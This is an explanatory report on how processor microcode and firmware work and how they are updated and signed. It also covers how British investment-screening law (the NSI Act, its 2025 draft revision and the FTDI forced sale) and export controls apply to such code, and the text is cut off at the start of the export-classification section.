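# Firmware and microcode as a regulated category: why investment and export rules reach the low-level code that controls processors

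## What are microcode and firmware, and how do they control a processor?

Microcode and firmware are programs that come with computing hardware and make it work. Microcode sits inside a processor and breaks complex instructions into small steps that the circuits can perform. Firmware sits in a memory chip on or near a device. It starts the hardware, configures it and often keeps controlling it while the power is on. A driver is part of an operating system, such as Windows or Linux, and sends commands to a particular piece of hardware. All three can be called low-level control code because they control how a processor operates at a level below the programs that people use.

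British investment law names microcode and firmware alongside chip designs, and export-control lists cover them as a kind of software. Governments regulate this code because of who can change it and what a change can do to a machine.

### From a program to the circuits

A compiler turns the source code a programmer writes into object code, the form a machine runs. Object code is a string of numbers. The instruction set architecture defines what those numbers mean by specifying which instructions a processor accepts and what each must do. Intel and AMD both build processors for the x86 architecture, so the same copy of Windows runs on either company's chips. The architecture fixes the result of each instruction, but the manufacturer decides how the circuits produce it.

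*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues, 2019) describes a processor as having two parts, a data path and a control unit. The data path does the arithmetic and holds the numbers, mostly in registers, which are small stores that each hold one value. The control unit reads each instruction and sends the electrical signals that make the data path carry it out. For an addition, for example, the signals make the data path fetch values from registers, add them and write the result back to a register.

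According to *Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (Mosier, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), recent Intel processors use fixed wiring for most of the work of the decoder, the part of the control unit that interprets instructions. An instruction that copies a number from memory to a register becomes a single micro-operation, a step simple enough for the circuits to carry out directly. A call to a subroutine whose address is stored in memory takes three micro-operations. The wired part of the decoder can produce at most three per instruction, or four on newer designs.

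Some instructions need far more micro-operations. XSAVE, which an operating system uses to store a program's register contents before switching to another program, takes 138 on Golden Cove, an Intel core design from 2021. For such instructions, a microsequencer reads the steps from a read-only memory inside the core, where each complex instruction has its own sequence. Each sequence is called a microprogram, an older term still used in export-control lists, and all the sequences together are the microcode. A counter holds the address of the next step. On each clock cycle, the microsequencer fetches three or four micro-operations and advances the counter, until it reaches a marker at the end of the sequence. XSAVE therefore occupies the microsequencer for at least 35 cycles.

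Microcode can also test a condition and run different steps depending on the result, as ordinary programs do. The x86 instruction CLD clears a flag that sets the direction in which certain copying instructions move through memory. Mosier and colleagues guessed that its microprogram would first test whether the flag was already clear, because changing the flag forces the rest of the processor to wait. They traced the instruction on Goldmont, an Intel core for low-power machines, and found that it does perform this test, taking a fast route if the flag is already clear and a slow one otherwise.

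Makers could in principle wire up every instruction. Koppe and colleagues explain that wiring is fast, but for a large instruction set the logic becomes very hard to design and test, and a mistake found late forces engineers to start over. With microcode, an idea that goes back to Maurice Wilkes in 1951, they can change the contents of a memory instead, though this makes the processor somewhat slower. Microcode also takes up little space. AMD's K8 and K10 processors, released between 2003 and 2013, store it in groups of three 64-bit steps plus a 32-bit word that can give the address of the next group. Koppe and colleagues give the example of an address space of 3,072 groups, which comes to about 86 kilobytes.

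Outsiders know little about what microcode contains. Mosier and colleagues knew of only one Intel core design, Goldmont, whose microcode was publicly available, and only because independent researchers had extracted it.

### How a maker repairs a processor after selling it

In 1994 Intel's Pentium turned out to give wrong answers to certain divisions. The developers of coreboot, an open-source firmware project, note that a microcode update could have corrected the fault, but the Pentium's microcode was set at the factory and couldn't be updated. Intel's Pentium Pro accepted updates in 1995, and AMD's K7 did in 1999.

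Nobody can alter a processor's built-in microcode once the chip is made, so updates go into a second, much smaller memory for patches. A set of match registers determines when the processor uses them. Koppe and colleagues worked out the arrangement on the K8 and K10, where a patch file contains replacement steps and up to eight addresses in the built-in microcode. The processor copies the steps into patch memory and the addresses into its match registers. Whenever the microsequencer reaches one of those addresses, control jumps to the patch. The new steps might, for example, check the inputs to an instruction and then jump back into the built-in microcode to finish executing it.

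Microcode updates can fix only some faults, because patch memory is small and some faults lie in circuits that microcode cannot reach. The extra checks can also slow the processor. On AMD's K7, the update mechanism itself was defective.

Patch memory also loses its contents when the power goes off. The processor therefore starts with its factory microcode, including any faults, and the machine must load the patch again. Intel's *microcode update guidance* sets out when this can happen. Intel prefers that the processor load the update before it runs the first instruction of the system firmware. To do this, the processor finds an update for its model in a table in the firmware's flash chip. The firmware can also load an update a little later. The operating system then checks whether it has a newer one, and an administrator can load an update on a running server. A restart generally clears the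 update as well, though Intel lists exceptions, including components that take effect only after a restart. According to coreboot, Intel defines a processor as the silicon together with its microcode update, and considers a chip without one to be running out of specification.

Microcode patches have been getting larger. Bae (2025), an Intel engineer, warned in a Linux proposal, *x86/microcode*, that loading them on a busy machine could now cause delays long enough to disrupt running work.

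A patch can change what an instruction does, so makers use digital signatures to let the chip reject patches from anyone else. The maker first computes a hash of the patch, a short fingerprint that, in a sound scheme, nobody can reproduce with different contents. It then combines the hash with its signing key, a secret number, and attaches the resulting signature to the file. The chip holds the matching public key, or a hash of it, and uses that key to confirm that the signature came from the secret key. Nobody can work backwards from the public key to make new signatures. If someone alters the patch, its hash no longer matches the signed one, and the chip rejects it.

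AMD's Zen processors carry out this signature check in two parts, according to Google researchers quoted by Solar Designer (2025) in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*. The chip checks the fingerprint of the public key, to make sure the key is AMD's, and the fingerprint of the patch. AMD computed both fingerprints with an unsuitable function, which allowed the researchers to forge patches. AMD has since replaced the function. Intel began signing microcode in 1995. AMD adopted strong protection only in 2011, and Koppe and colleagues chose the K8 and K10 because those chips did not verify a signature at all. Makers now also encrypt patches so that others cannot easily read them, according to *CustomProcessingUnit* (2023), a study of Intel microcode.

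### A random number that was too often zero

A fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors shows how such faults are discovered and repaired. RDSEED is an x86 instruction that returns a random number from circuits inside the processor. Programs use this number to generate encryption keys. The processor also sets a one-bit flag to 1 if the attempt succeeded or 0 if no random number was ready.

In October 2025 Gregory Price told the Linux kernel mailing list that RDSEED, an instruction that supplies random numbers, was returning zero and reporting success on some of AMD's Zen 5 chips. This happened in more than 10 per cent of the apparently successful attempts, but a random 32-bit number should be zero only about once in four billion. Price reproduced the fault by running two tasks per core, one that called RDSEED repeatedly and another that kept about 90 per cent of the machine's memory busy. Anvin (2025),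 in *x86/amd*, replied the same day, insisting that RDSEED must never fail silently on any maker's chip. He wanted Linux to err on the side of disabling it until AMD had found the cause.

AMD confirmed within a week that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the RDSEED instruction were faulty and that the 64-bit form worked correctly. It suggested that until a patch arrived, programmers could use the 64-bit form, hide RDSEED from software, or treat every zero as a failure and retry. On 28 October AMD released microcode for its EPYC 9005 server processors. Most other affected chips had to wait for new system firmware, which AMD scheduled for delivery to computer makers between 10 November and 26 December.

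A Linux fix by Price (2025), in *x86/CPU/AMD*, also works around the broken RDSEED instruction, which only AMD could repair. Borislav Petkov of AMD rewrote the fix and merged it on 28 October. It makes the kernel read the processor's microcode revision at start-up. If the revision is too old, Linux switches RDSEED off and prints a warning.

After the patch, an owner sees a new revision number and RDSEED stops returning the erroneous zeros, but how the patch fixes the fault is harder to know. If Zen 5 works like AMD's older chips, a match register now detects when the processor reaches RDSEED's built-in steps and redirects the microsequencer to corrected ones. *Toward Verifiable Microcode*, a 2026 conference talk, gives this guess some support. Its analysis separated Zen 5 patch files into metadata, cryptographic material, redirection state and executable code, which is roughly the layout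 used for AMD's older K8 chips.

### From the power switch to the operating system

Zhao and Lie (2020), in *Is Hardware More Secure than Software?*, credit the word firmware to Ascher Opler in the 1960s. The US standards agency NIST describes firmware as software that provides "low-level control" of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. NIST's online glossary lists several definitions, including software in read-only memory, programs that cannot change while they run, and instructions in flash memory, which a machine can rewrite. The last fits a modern computer best, because its owner can replace most of the firmware. The boundary between firmware and microcode is also unclear. Intel's *Runtime Microcode Update* (2023) describes microcode updates as a way to update "the processor firmware".

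A computer needs firmware because it cannot start directly from its operating system. When the power comes on, main memory is empty and the processor has not yet detected the attached hardware. The first code to run is usually a small program that the chip maker stored in read-only memory at the factory. On AMD machines, this program runs on the Secure Processor, a small separate core that starts before the main ones.

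On a machine with a full chain of checks, the early hardware then verifies the system firmware before letting it run. People still call this firmware the BIOS, although most machines now follow a newer standard, UEFI. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency* describes how a root of trust checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, and the machine then validates each later piece in turn, up to the kernel. A root of trust is a component that the other checks rely on but do not verify. The guide *Other Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR) Implementations* lists processor microcode and separate programmable chips among the possible roots of trust, and adds that many customers choose a separate chip because microcode protects only a limited part of the machine.

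Once running, the system firmware prepares main memory, finds the attached devices and may load a microcode update. Then it looks for an operating system. With Secure Boot, a UEFI feature, it checks the signature on the program that loads the operating system against stored certificates. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) explains that if a program has no usable signature, the machine can instead store a hash of that exact program. The guidance also describes a deny list of revoked certificates and programs, which lets a vendor withdraw trust from something it once approved.

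The loader then checks the kernel, and the kernel starts the drivers. Whether the kernel checks the drivers' signatures depends on how the owner has set it up. Linux also updates microcode at this stage. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Microcode Loader*, the kernel reads the patch from a file early in start-up, so that the patch can correct a fault before it affects the rest of the kernel.

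A successful check at any stage shows that the code was signed with an accepted key and has not been altered since. The checks don't test the code's quality, so the Zen 5 chips with the faulty RDSEED would have passed every one.

Each stage also depends on the ones before it, so repairing one may require updating an earlier one first. *EntrySign* (2026), an advisory from the publisher of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, describes how AMD moved to a new signature format for patches after a flaw in its signature check came to light. A machine with old system firmware cannot verify patches in the new format, and the operating system cannot add this ability because the check belongs to an earlier stage. Newer versions of Linux detect such machines and give them the last compatible patch, from October 2025. To get later patches, the owner must first install new system firmware from the computer's maker,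 if the maker has produced any.

### The other processors in the machine

Processors other than the main one also run firmware. Zhao and Lie describe Intel's Management Engine as a stand-alone computer with its own operating system inside the chipset, the silicon that connects the main processor to the rest of a PC. Companies use it to manage office computers remotely. It can observe and control the main system, whose operating system has no comparable power over it. AMD's Secure Processor sits within the main processor and, among other functions, helps protect microcode updates. When AMD replaced its faulty signature check, an update to the Secure Processor put the new check in place before the main cores could load any patch.

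Servers also have another computer on the motherboard, called the baseboard management controller. It has its own processor and firmware, usually has its own network connection, and keeps working while the server is switched off. An administrator in another building can use it to turn the server on, read the server's temperature or replace its system firmware.

Graphics cards have long carried a small piece of firmware that the main processor runs at start-up to get a picture on the screen. The graphics processors that companies now use for AI have their own controllers. On recent Nvidia chips, the driver loads firmware from a file into a control processor, which then takes over much of the work of initialising and managing the chip. Other AI processors typically have controllers for functions such as power, clock speed and memory.

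Disks, network cards and keyboards also have firmware. The guide *Platform Firmware Resiliency* explains that a device may keep its firmware in its own memory, or the system firmware may store it and pass it to the device at start-up. Checking the system firmware therefore does not necessarily cover the firmware in other devices. A hard-disk controller, for example, may need a root of trust separate from the main machine's, according to TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks*. Zhao and Lie cite a test of USB devices in which only one of 52 chip families had any defence against someone replacing its firmware.

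### Who can change what

Zhao and Lie compare hardware, firmware and software by two properties that are useful here. Privilege is the ability of one component to observe and control another. Immutability is resistance to change. Hardware has the most privilege and, once made, stays as it is. Firmware comes next in privilege, but it is still code, so it stays unaltered only if some other component prevents changes. Applying the same questions to low-level control code gives roughly this picture:

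| Code | Where it resides | What it controls | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcode | Read-only memory in the processor; patches in volatile memory beside it | The behaviour of complex instructions, beneath every operating system | The processor maker, through signed patches |
| System firmware | Flash memory on the motherboard | Start-up and hardware settings, before the operating system runs | Usually the computer maker, with the owner's permission |
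| Device firmware | Memory on the device, or a file that the machine loads at start-up | The device, and sometimes the whole machine | The device maker; on unprotected devices, anyone with access |
| Drivers | The disk, with the operating system | One piece of hardware, often with the operating system's own privileges | The device maker, the operating system's publisher or an administrator |

Code that runs close to the hardware is not necessarily written in a low-level language. That term usually means a language close to the processor's own instructions, such as machine code or assembly, which gives those instructions readable names. Programmers write much firmware, and most drivers, in C. C is not usually called low-level, because the same program can be compiled for an x86 or an Arm processor and the programmer need not know which registers it will use. But C also lets firmware programmers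 write to the exact memory addresses that control the hardware, which is why they like it. Whatever the source language, the flash chip stores machine code. Whether firmware counts as code in a low-level language therefore depends on whether one looks at the source code or the object code, and the wording of British investment law gives that distinction practical consequences.

### Source code, signing key and update channel

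Control of this code can also be split between parties, because one can hold the source code, another the signing key and a third the channel that delivers updates.

Someone with the source code can read how the firmware works, look for faults and build a modified version. Processor makers keep the source code for microcode confidential, but some system firmware has public source code, including coreboot and the firmware from TianoCore, the project behind a widely used UEFI implementation. Even with the source code, a reader cannot install a modified version on every machine, because some hardware rejects firmware without the maker's signature.

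The signing key makes the hardware accept code, and its holder does not strictly need the source. Koppe and colleagues wrote working patches for AMD processors without AMD's source code by experimenting to work out how the chips encode their micro-operations. They could run the patches because those chips did not check signatures. On a later chip, the same knowledge would have been of little use without the key or a flaw in the signature check.

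A signed file reaches a machine through an update channel, which can be quite open. Intel puts its microcode files on a public website, and Linux publishers pass them on. AMD's new system firmware goes first to computer makers, who adapt it to their products and release it when they are ready. AMD sent them its corrected signature check in December 2024, and in January 2025 the board maker ASUS listed the fix on a download page before AMD and Google had announced the flaw. Delay is a more common problem than early disclosure, and it is sometimes deliberate. Ubuntu, for example, holds newer AMD microcode back from any release whose kernel cannot yet choose the right patch for an old machine.

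The buyer of a whole processor company would normally acquire the source code, the signing key and the company's role in distributing updates. A licensee might receive the source code but not the key. A board maker delivers microcode to millions of machines but cannot read or change it.

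## What does British investment law say about this code, and how has it been used?

The buyer of a British firmware company may need the government's permission. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can examine a purchase that might harm national security, attach conditions to it, block it or order the buyer to undo it. In 17 sensitive areas of the economy, anyone who buys control of a company must report the purchase and get approval before completing it. One of those areas is computing hardware, whose rules mention low-level control code twice.

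### The wording of Schedule 6

The regulations that list the sensitive activities, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), came into force on 4 January 2022. Schedule 6 covers computing hardware. Most of it concerns "computer processing units", a term that takes in six kinds of chip:

- central processing units, the main processors of ordinary computers
- field programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after buying the chip
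- microcontrollers, small self-contained processors that run things like heating systems and factory machines
- systems on a chip, which combine a processor with other components, as in a phone
- graphics processors
- specialist processors for AI

A company falls under Schedule 6 if it owns, creates, supplies or exploits certain intellectual property relating to processors, their designs, their instruction set architecture, memory chips, or "code, written in a low-level language, that can control how such units operate".

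A company also falls under the schedule if it designs, maintains or delivers a service for the "secure provisioning or management" of this code, or of a processor's roots of trust. The regulations do not define secure provisioning. In the chip industry, provisioning usually means giving a new device the keys, identity and code it needs before anyone uses it. If the regulations follow that usage, they cover a contractor that writes keys into chips at the factory, and probably one that signs or distributes firmware updates for another company, even if the contractor owns none of the code. The wording therefore seems to cover all three ways of controlling code: holding the source, holding the signing key and running the update channel.

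The rest of the schedule covers companies that fabricate or package processors and memory chips. Code plays no part there.

The UK government's guidance for buyers on the 17 areas under the *National Security and Investment Act* gives three examples of low-level code: microcode, drivers and "firmware for roots of trust". Its example of a root of trust is a cryptographic key tied to one device, which can prove that device's identity or check someone else's signature. The firmware example does not cover most of the firmware in a computer, which runs only after something else has checked it, or controls a part such as a keyboard that has no security function. The government says its examples are not exhaustive, so it may regard that firmware as low-level code too.

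Chips designed for a single application mostly fall outside Schedule 6. The guidance places them under Advanced Materials instead, so the schedule's provisions on code apply to their firmware only if the chip is also one of the six kinds of processor.

### When a buyer has to report

A buyer must report a notifiable acquisition, which is a purchase that gives it enough control over a company that carries on a listed activity in the UK. According to the Cabinet Office's *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, a purchase qualifies if it raises the buyer's holding of shares or votes above 25 per cent, above 50 per cent, or to 75 per cent or more. It also qualifies if the buyer gains voting rights that let it pass or block the company's resolutions, whatever their percentage.

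Schedule 6 has no minimum turnover, whereas the rules for communications networks start at £50 million, and British buyers have the same duty to report a purchase as foreign ones. Buying a parent company can also trigger the duty. In one of the Cabinet Office's examples, A buys 51 per cent of B, which owns 51 per cent of C, which owns 26 per cent of D. Only D does sensitive work, but A must report the purchase because an unbroken chain of majority stakes leads from A to C, and C holds more than 25 per cent of D. Even a transfer between two subsidiaries of the same group can require approval.

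If the buyer completes a notifiable acquisition without approval, the acquisition is void, so in law the buyer has not acquired the shares, even if it has paid for them and joined the board. It may also face civil or criminal penalties.

Ministers can also call in many purchases that nobody has to report, such as the purchase of an asset, or of a 20 per cent stake that gives the buyer material influence over a company's policy. Under the Act, assets include ideas, information and techniques with economic value, and a contract that gives someone the right to use an asset can count as an acquisition. A foreign chip maker that licensed the source code of British boot firmware would therefore not have to report the deal, but ministers could still examine it.

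This matters more for code than for a factory, because a licensee can take a complete copy of the source code while the company keeps its own copy and its shares don't change hands. The compulsory part of the system does not cover that transaction, so the government has to learn of it some other way. The government does examine deals in knowledge. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office published a decision on one in the chip industry, *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property* (2026). The seller was the University of Birmingham, the buyer was Lace Lithography, and the know-how concerned a way of making advanced chips with beams of atoms.

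### Why the government wants to know

The government explains in its guidance that computing hardware underpins critical infrastructure and defence, and that risks can emerge "upstream of the final product", including vulnerabilities that could cause harm. Low-level code fits that description because microcode and boot firmware go into a chip or circuit board long before the finished machine reaches a power station, whose engineers may never see the source code.

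In *The 'computing hardware' sector and the NS&I Act*, the lawyer Khurana suggests that the government wanted to stop hostile actors from gaining access to, or control over, products they could use to cause harm, and from finding vulnerabilities. Screening company purchases can delay the discovery of flaws but can't prevent it, because people can study code without buying the company that makes it, as Koppe and colleagues showed with AMD's older microcode. Outsiders can't work out a signing key in the same way, and buying the company that holds it is one of the few lawful ways to get it. The case for screening is therefore stronger when the buyer would gain the power to change code than when it would only learn how the code works.

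Khurana mainly objects that the definition is too broad. It covers hardware for everyday phones and smart assistants, which seem fairly harmless for security, and businesses that may not see themselves as part of the processor industry. He expects the government to answer that the technology is dual-use, because someone can adapt a harmless product for a sensitive setting, and the supply chain is much the same whether the chip ends up in a phone or in a nuclear reactor's control system. A hostile buyer could therefore learn something useful from a consumer business.

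The government's likely answer is fairly convincing for code. A company that writes firmware for a microcontroller often doesn't know where the microcontroller will be used, because distributors sell the same part to makers of thermostats and industrial controls. If the duty to report depended on the final use, many buyers of such companies couldn't tell whether it applied to them. This supports a broad rule about widely used processors, but not necessarily the same treatment for every piece of code written for them, and the regulations leave considerable doubt about which pieces they cover.

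### Is C a low-level language?

Schedule 6 does not define "low-level language", and in ordinary usage C is not one. "Written in" also suggests the source code, the form in which a person wrote the program. On this reading, the Schedule's line on code would exclude boot firmware that a company wrote entirely in C but include a rival's assembly version of it. That would be odd, because both versions end up as machine code and give their owner the same control over the processor.

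The definition could instead be applied to object code, since machine code is a low-level language by any definition. But a compiled spreadsheet program is also machine code, and it also determines what the processor does while it runs. If object code is enough, only the words "can control how such units operate" separate firmware from spreadsheets, and the regulations do not explain what counts as control. Every web browser interprets instructions from other programs, and Khurana thinks the definition could cover a software company whose code does this.

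The government probably means code that makes hardware work, whatever language it is written in. The guidance's examples include microcode, drivers and firmware for roots of trust, which all serve that purpose, unlike spreadsheets. Programmers write most drivers in C, so drivers would be a strange example if C never counted. However, guidance does not change the regulations, and a court could still interpret "low-level language" as a programmer would.

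The programming language may not decide many cases. Boot firmware usually begins with a short stretch of assembly, because C code needs working memory and main memory isn't ready when the power comes on. A company that wrote that stretch owns some low-level code on any reading of the term. Schedule 6 also covers intellectual property relating to processors in general, and firmware that runs on only one family of chips plausibly relates to those chips. A lawyer for the buyer could object that if the general words already covered such firmware, the separate line about code would be unnecessary.

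There is a smaller doubt about the wording of Schedule 6, which applies to a company whose activities "consist of" one or more of those listed. A strict reading might exclude a company that makes medical scanners and writes a little firmware on the side. Under the government's guidance, a company need only be involved in a listed activity, which would include the scanner maker.

### A draft without the words "low-level"

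In July 2025 the UK government proposed replacing this wording in a consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025). A draft schedule called Semiconductors would merge Schedule 6 with the semiconductor part of Advanced Materials. The draft has no entry for low-level code. Firmware appears by name only in the definition of roots of trust, which keeps its 2021 wording and covers hardware, firmware or software that is "inherently trusted to perform critical security functions".

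Despite the deletion, the rest of the draft appears to keep ordinary firmware companies subject to screening. It lists eleven activities, including research, development, production, verification, providing know-how or services, and owning or creating intellectual property. A company would fall under the schedule if it did any of these "in relation to" any device on a long list, which includes all six kinds of processor and adds coprocessors, accelerators and signal-processing chips. Writing firmware for a microcontroller seems to count as development in relation to that device, and the finished source code seems to count as related intellectual property. The draft also covers companies whose activities "consist of or include" the listed ones, which would settle the doubt about the scanner maker.

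The government described the change as a clarification and estimated that it would leave the number of notifications unchanged, which suggests that it did not intend to release a whole class of companies. The table compares the likely effect of the two texts.

| Code or service | Schedule 6 (2021) | Draft Semiconductors schedule (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Microcode | An example in the guidance | Probably included, as intellectual property relating to processors |
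| Drivers | An example in the guidance, though most are in C | Uncertain; depends on how closely the driver relates to a listed device |
| Firmware that acts as a root of trust | An example in the guidance | Included in the definition of roots of trust |
| Other boot firmware in C | Uncertain, because of "low-level language" | Probably included, as development or intellectual property relating to processors |
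| Signing or updating another company's firmware | Probably included, as secure provisioning or management | Probably included, as a service for processors |

On balance, the draft replaces a badly worded test with a vague one. Buyers would have to ask how closely code must relate to a processor to be covered, rather than which language the programmers used. The answer isn't obvious, especially for drivers. A driver for a graphics processor clearly relates to a listed device. A printer's driver controls a printer that may contain a microcontroller, but it would be absurd to cover the driver for that reason alone.

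The term "enabler" brings in little extra firmware. The draft uses the word for anything used to design or manufacture the listed devices, and boot firmware runs after manufacture. Test code that a chip maker runs on new designs might qualify.

The UK government published its reply to the consultation in March 2026, in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). Of the 41 responses, 23 dealt with the Semiconductors schedule. Respondents broadly supported a single schedule, but some wanted the government to leave out mature technology, and some objected that "enabler" and the development and production activities were too broad. Several pointed to language that might extend the schedule beyond the semiconductor industry.

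In the foreword, the minister promised changes to several schedules, including this one, to reduce low-risk notifications, but the detailed reply on semiconductors offers much less. The government will clarify what packaging means, make clear that the schedule covers all certified designs, materials, parts and products, and write new guidance. It will not change the scope, which it considers intentionally broad because semiconductors have both civil and military uses and other critical technologies depend on them. Its account of the schedule mentions neither firmware nor low-level code, so the new guidance will have to explain whether the schedule covers them.

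The minister said he intended to bring the changes to Parliament later in 2026. In July, according to Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues at the law firm Linklaters, the government's latest annual report still referred to "forthcoming legislation". At the end of September, *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, said the changes still required secondary legislation. Ministers had to lay the 2021 regulations in draft and get both Houses to approve them, and a new schedule would presumably follow the same route. Until Parliament approves one, buyers have to work with the 2021 text.

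### Selling 30 per cent of a firmware company

Suppose a company in Cambridge has a dozen engineers who write boot firmware for microcontrollers, nearly all of it in C. The founders agree to sell 30 per cent of the shares to an investor who currently holds none.

The investor's stake would pass 25 per cent, so the only remaining question is whether the company does listed work in the UK. Under the present text, if the engineers wrote the start-up routine in assembly, the company owns intellectual property in low-level code, and the investor must report. If every line is in C, the investor's lawyer would probably still conclude that the government would expect a report, because the guidance includes drivers and root-of-trust firmware among its examples. If the company also signs firmware releases for its customers or loads keys into their chips, that work would probably count as a secure provisioning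 service, whatever language the firmware is in.

Under the July 2025 draft, the lawyer would ask what the firmware does. If it is the first code to run, nothing has checked it, and it checks the signature on everything after it, it is a root of trust and the investor must report. If a separate security chip checks the firmware before it runs, the firmware is probably not a root of trust. But the company still develops firmware for microcontrollers and owns the result, and the draft appears to cover both activities. The investor would very likely have to report under either text, but for different reasons.

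A cautious investor would report a purchase even if the lawyer doubted that the duty applied, because the government clears most deals within 30 working days and wrongly failing to report could make the purchase void. However, compulsory and voluntary notifications use different forms, and the government must reject a notification made on the wrong one. An investor who can't tell whether the duty applies may ask officials for their view, but officials don't guarantee how quickly they will answer.

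Small changes to the deal could change whether the investor must report it. At exactly 25 per cent, the investor would not have to report unless the shares carried the power to pass or block resolutions. A 20 per cent stake with a board seat might give material influence, which ministers could examine but the investor would not have to report. After buying 30 per cent, the investor could usually go up to 40 per cent without a new notification, because that crosses no threshold, but would need one to go up to 55 per cent. If the investor took a licence to the source code and no shares, it would not have to report.

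### How often ministers intervene

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, up from 1,143 a year earlier, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Of these, 1,135 were mandatory and 147 voluntary. The other 42 were retrospective, meaning the buyer had completed a notifiable purchase without approval and was asking the government to validate it. Some buyers evidently don't realise that the duty to notify applies to them.

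Few notifications lead to a full investigation. According to Bristows, the law firm where Khurana is a partner, officials called in 54 of the 1,220 notified purchases they reviewed in the year for full investigation, or 4.4 per cent. RUSI notes that that rate has barely changed for three years. Officials also called in six purchases that nobody had notified, which they found by monitoring the market. Nine purchases ended in a final order, which ministers use to impose conditions on a deal, block it or undo it. Only one of the nine orders blocked a deal, a Chinese-backed purchase of assets held by Versarien, a British graphene company.

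These figures cover all 17 areas, and defence accounted for 58 per cent of notifications. RUSI lists semiconductors among the fields that feature heavily in the cases officials escalate. It also found that buyers with British links accounted for 52 per cent of call-ins, against 30 per cent for Chinese links and 23 per cent for American ones. The shares total more than 100 per cent because a buyer can have more than one origin.

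Khurana suggested that the definition might strike about the right balance if the government intervened in only a small proportion of cases. The system does well by that standard, but this also means that officials took no further action on about 95 per cent of the notified purchases they reviewed, after the buyers had paid lawyers and waited. The legal fees and delay are trivial for a large chip company, but may matter more to a twelve-person firmware company that needs an investor's money by a certain date.

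### The forced sale of FTDI

The order that comes closest to low-level code concerns Future Technology Devices International (FTDI), a Scottish chip company that specialises in USB technology. FTDI Holding Limited, owned by Chinese investment funds, acquired 80.2 per cent of FTDI's shares on 7 December 2021. The Act's main provisions took effect four weeks later, so the buyer had no duty to report the purchase. But ministers may call in purchases completed on or after 12 November 2020, and they called this one in on 22 November 2023. A year later they ordered FTDI Holding to sell its whole stake.

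The UK government's notice of the order, *Acquisition of 80.2% of shares in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2024), gives two reasons for it. Someone could deploy UK-developed semiconductor technology and the associated intellectual property in ways contrary to national security, and the ownership of FTDI could pose a risk to critical national infrastructure that uses its products. Linklaters summarises the first risk as a transfer of technology to China, as does Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Confirms High Bar to Challenging Government's FDI Decisions*, but the notice doesn't name China.

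Firmware, microcode and drivers do not appear in the notice either. FTDI's intellectual property could well include such code, and an owner could in principle use it against infrastructure. In 2014, an FTDI driver update stopped counterfeit chips from working. But an owner could also cut off supplies, alter the chips themselves or pass on information about customers. The notice doesn't indicate which of these risks ministers had in mind, so the order is weak evidence that they see low-level code as a danger in its own right. It is better evidence for the argument about dual use, because USB chips are ordinary components and the government still concluded that critical infrastructure depended on FTDI's products.

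FTDI Holding challenged the order in court. In February 2025 a judge refused to suspend the order while the case continued, and on 25 July 2025 the High Court rejected the challenge (Ashurst, *High Court rejects second judicial review challenge of NSIA final order*). One issue was when the government became "aware" of the purchase, because it has six months from that point to call a deal in, and it had called this one in nearly two years after the purchase. The only earlier challenge under the Act, by companies in the LetterOne group, had also failed. Forsters' *2:nil* notes that in both cases the judges considered the government better placed than the courts to assess risks to national security. A buyer that disagrees with ministers about the danger of a piece of code is therefore unlikely to persuade a court to overrule them.

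The deadline for selling the FTDI stake passed in early February 2026 without a sale, which triggered a forced sale, Li reported in *UK Deadline Triggers Forced Sale of Chinese Stake in Chipmaker FTDI*. On 1 July 2026 ministers approved a buyer, Willow Vision Limited, in a second order. They attached conditions on payments, communications between the parties and what FTDI may do after the sale, and varied the order on 4 August, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026).

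In the UK government's notice, *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026), the unusual reason given for the second order is the risk that someone could use the *past* ownership of FTDI against critical infrastructure. The government made the order more than four and a half years after the original purchase. A forced sale can remove an owner's votes, control of signing keys and say over future updates, but it cannot take back what the owner has already learned, and a company's source code can be copied in minutes. The notice does not indicate that anyone copied FTDI's code. Still, if the danger lies partly in knowledge of the code, ministers can do much more about it before a purchase than after, which is the best practical argument for making buyers report in advance.

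## How do export controls classify firmware and microcode?

A foreign chip maker that licenses British source code without buying shares does not have to report the deal under investment law. Export controls can still apply, because they depend on what leaves the country and who receives it, regardless of who owns the company. They cover physical goods, files sent by email and sometimes conversations between engineers.

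The control lists class both microcode and firmware as software, but the main entries for chips and computers were not written with firmware in mind. Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on the hardware the code belongs to and on the buyer.

### Equipment, software and technology

Most of the lists derive from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control. The arrangement has no legal force, so its members write the lists into their own law. The EU's version is an annex to its 2021 Dual-Use Regulation. The UK kept the EU's earlier list when it left and has since amended it. The American version is the Commerce Control List, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains under the Export Administration Regulations.

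All these lists sort items by field and then by type. Electronics is category 3, computers category 4, and telecommunications and information security category 5. Within each category, the letter A stands for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. A controlled chip therefore has a code beginning 3A. Software for it may fall under 3D, and knowledge of how to design it may fall under 3E.

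Technology here means information needed to develop, make, install, run or repair an item. It can take the form of a drawing, a manual or speech. A firmware file is software, but an engineer's explanation of why the firmware raises one voltage before another is technology.

The American codes often match the European ones, though BIS has added its own entries. The two that matter most for AI hardware, both in force since October 2022, are 3A090, which covers high-performance chips, and 4A090, which covers the computers that contain them.

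Most hardware entries set a technical threshold, such as a speed, so they do not cover ordinary parts. Export law therefore has a different reach from British investment law. An investor buying 30 per cent of the Cambridge firmware company would probably have to report the purchase. But the company could usually email its microcontroller code to a customer abroad without an export licence, unless the code contained controlled encryption or the company knew of a military use.

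### Is firmware software?
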